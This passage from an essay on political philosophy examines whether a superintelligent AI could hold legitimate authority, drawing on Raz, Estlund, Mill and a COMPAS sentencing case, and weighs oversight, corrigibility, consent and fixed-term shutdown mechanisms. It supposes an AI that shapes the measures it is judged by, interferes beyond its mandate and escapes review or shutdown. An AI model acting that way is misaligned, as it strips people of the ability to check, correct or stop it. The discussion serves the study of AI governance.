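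She still has to be able to tell whether the doctor is any good, and her blood sugar readings help. Rost says that Raz limits his account to cases where people can assess the authority's record independently. They can do this for a central bank, though the bank changes the economy it is judged on. A far more capable AI would be harder to assess. It might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it could foresee and influence the measures people would judge it by.

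A good record in medicine would also justify following the AI's advice only about medicine. People have no measurement like blood sugar for checking the machinery on Mercury. They mostly have no existing reasons for it to compute one thing instead of another, so on Raz's account the AI's authority there has little basis.

David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't give someone the right to command, and he calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian at a dinner party may know best what everyone should eat, but she has no right to order the other guests to eat it. Rost applies the point to a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. The court let judges use the program to inform their sentences, with warnings about its limits, but not to determine them.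 Rost argues that accuracy alone, however great, would not give a program the right to decide who goes to prison.

Estlund's argument readily allows AI advisers. But an AI remains an adviser only while people can disagree with it on good grounds. If COMPAS had turned out to be right every time a judge overruled it, judges would soon have stopped overruling it, and the program would have been setting sentences without anyone having given it the authority.

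### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Rost tests a much more cautious arrangement than handover. A superintelligent AI has one limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, while national and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend, replace or dissolve the AI, and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the AI is trying to do its job. He assesses the arrangement on six dimensions and finds that it fails on four of them because of the gap in ability itself between people and the AI.

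- *Legitimacy*: citizens should be able to assess the reasons behind power over them, which they can't do if those reasons are beyond human understanding.
- *Non-domination*: an AI that far outclasses its overseers can interfere at will, whatever its constitution says.
- *Subsidiarity*, the principle that the lowest level of government able to handle a problem should do so: the AI would outperform every parliament at nearly everything. Parliaments would keep giving it more work, or approve afterwards of what it had done in an emergency.
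- *Resilience*: a great deal would depend on a single system that might fail.

Subsidiarity and resilience look fixable, since independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the AI's job and several AIs could check one another. Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, because thinkers such as Pettit assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Rost thinks the other two dimensions, accountability and corrigibility (people's ability to correct the AI or shut it down), depend mainly on technical progress.

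He also argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together. Ordinary institutions have several separate safeguards. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and refuse a second term. With a superintelligent AI, people have to understand its reasons, evaluate its work and contest its decisions, and all three depend on being able to follow what it does. Three independent checks that each catch a serious abuse 80% of the time would all miss it in only 0.8% of cases. If all three depended on the same group of people understanding the AI, and that group understood it 80% of the time, they would all miss the abuse in 20% of cases.

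Rost admits that his standards come from democratic theory, so an AI beyond human understanding might seem bound to fail them. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. That is a fair reply to the charge that he chose standards an AI would have to fail, but it doesn't show that they are the right ones. Someone who cares only about results would drop at least two of them.

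Rost may also overstate how much evaluating work depends on understanding it. In November 2026 the Lean community certified the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone fully understood it. With an exact enough specification, people can evaluate work they can't follow, and some checks may still work when others fail. Rost suggests restricting a superintelligent authority to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. But the AI's work beyond what meets people's needs has the fewest outcomes they can judge.

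### Agreeing to what nobody can undo

People could remove many of these complaints by agreeing to the arrangement. If they knowingly chose not to look at what the AI does with the rest of its effort, it would not be interfering without consent, and it would have the authorisation that Groll requires. It is less clear that they can consent to an arrangement they could never later review or revoke.

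Mill's answer comes from his discussion in *On Liberty* of people who sell themselves into slavery. He defends treating such contracts as void, as nearly every country does. Others should normally accept a man's choices out of respect for his liberty, and his staying in an arrangement is some evidence that it suits him. But a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, so his staying is no sign that he is content. "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom," Mill wrote. He thought this reasoning applied far beyond slavery, and he doubted that any agreements except those about money should leave people no way out.

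Still, people often make irreversible choices, and others rightly let them. A woman who gives a kidney to her sister can't take it back, but she stays free to decide everything else. Defenders of a permanent arrangement could say that giving up the remainder is similar, because people would still choose their work, friends and homes, and would lose only a say over resources they could never have used. This would be a good argument if the remainder could not affect them, but an AI that nobody can ever check or stop could use the remainder to end those choices. People would keep them only as long as the AI allowed.

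Consent given by vote also lapses over time, as people who had no vote replace those who did. Mill's slave, by contrast, signed his own contract. The median age of the world's people is about 31. If it stayed there, half of the people alive 31 years after a vote would have been born since. After only 13 years, half would have been either unborn or under 18 when the vote was held. Better medicine might slow this by keeping the original voters alive.

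People would need to be able to both review the arrangement and end it for their continued consent to mean much. Without review, they would seldom know when to end it, and they could only complain about any problems they found if they had no power to end it.

A fixed term would help, because the arrangement would lapse unless people voted to renew it. The AI would then have to explain what it does with the rest of its effort well enough to win each vote. Ancient Rome gave its dictators full authority in an emergency for at most six months, and Cincinnatus is said to have resigned in 458 BC after sixteen days. Rost points out that this worked while a dictator was not much more powerful than the people around him and had to live among them afterwards. An AI would not face that pressure to step down, so people would need some way to enforce the end of its term, such as power stations that shut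 down on that date unless human operators restart them.
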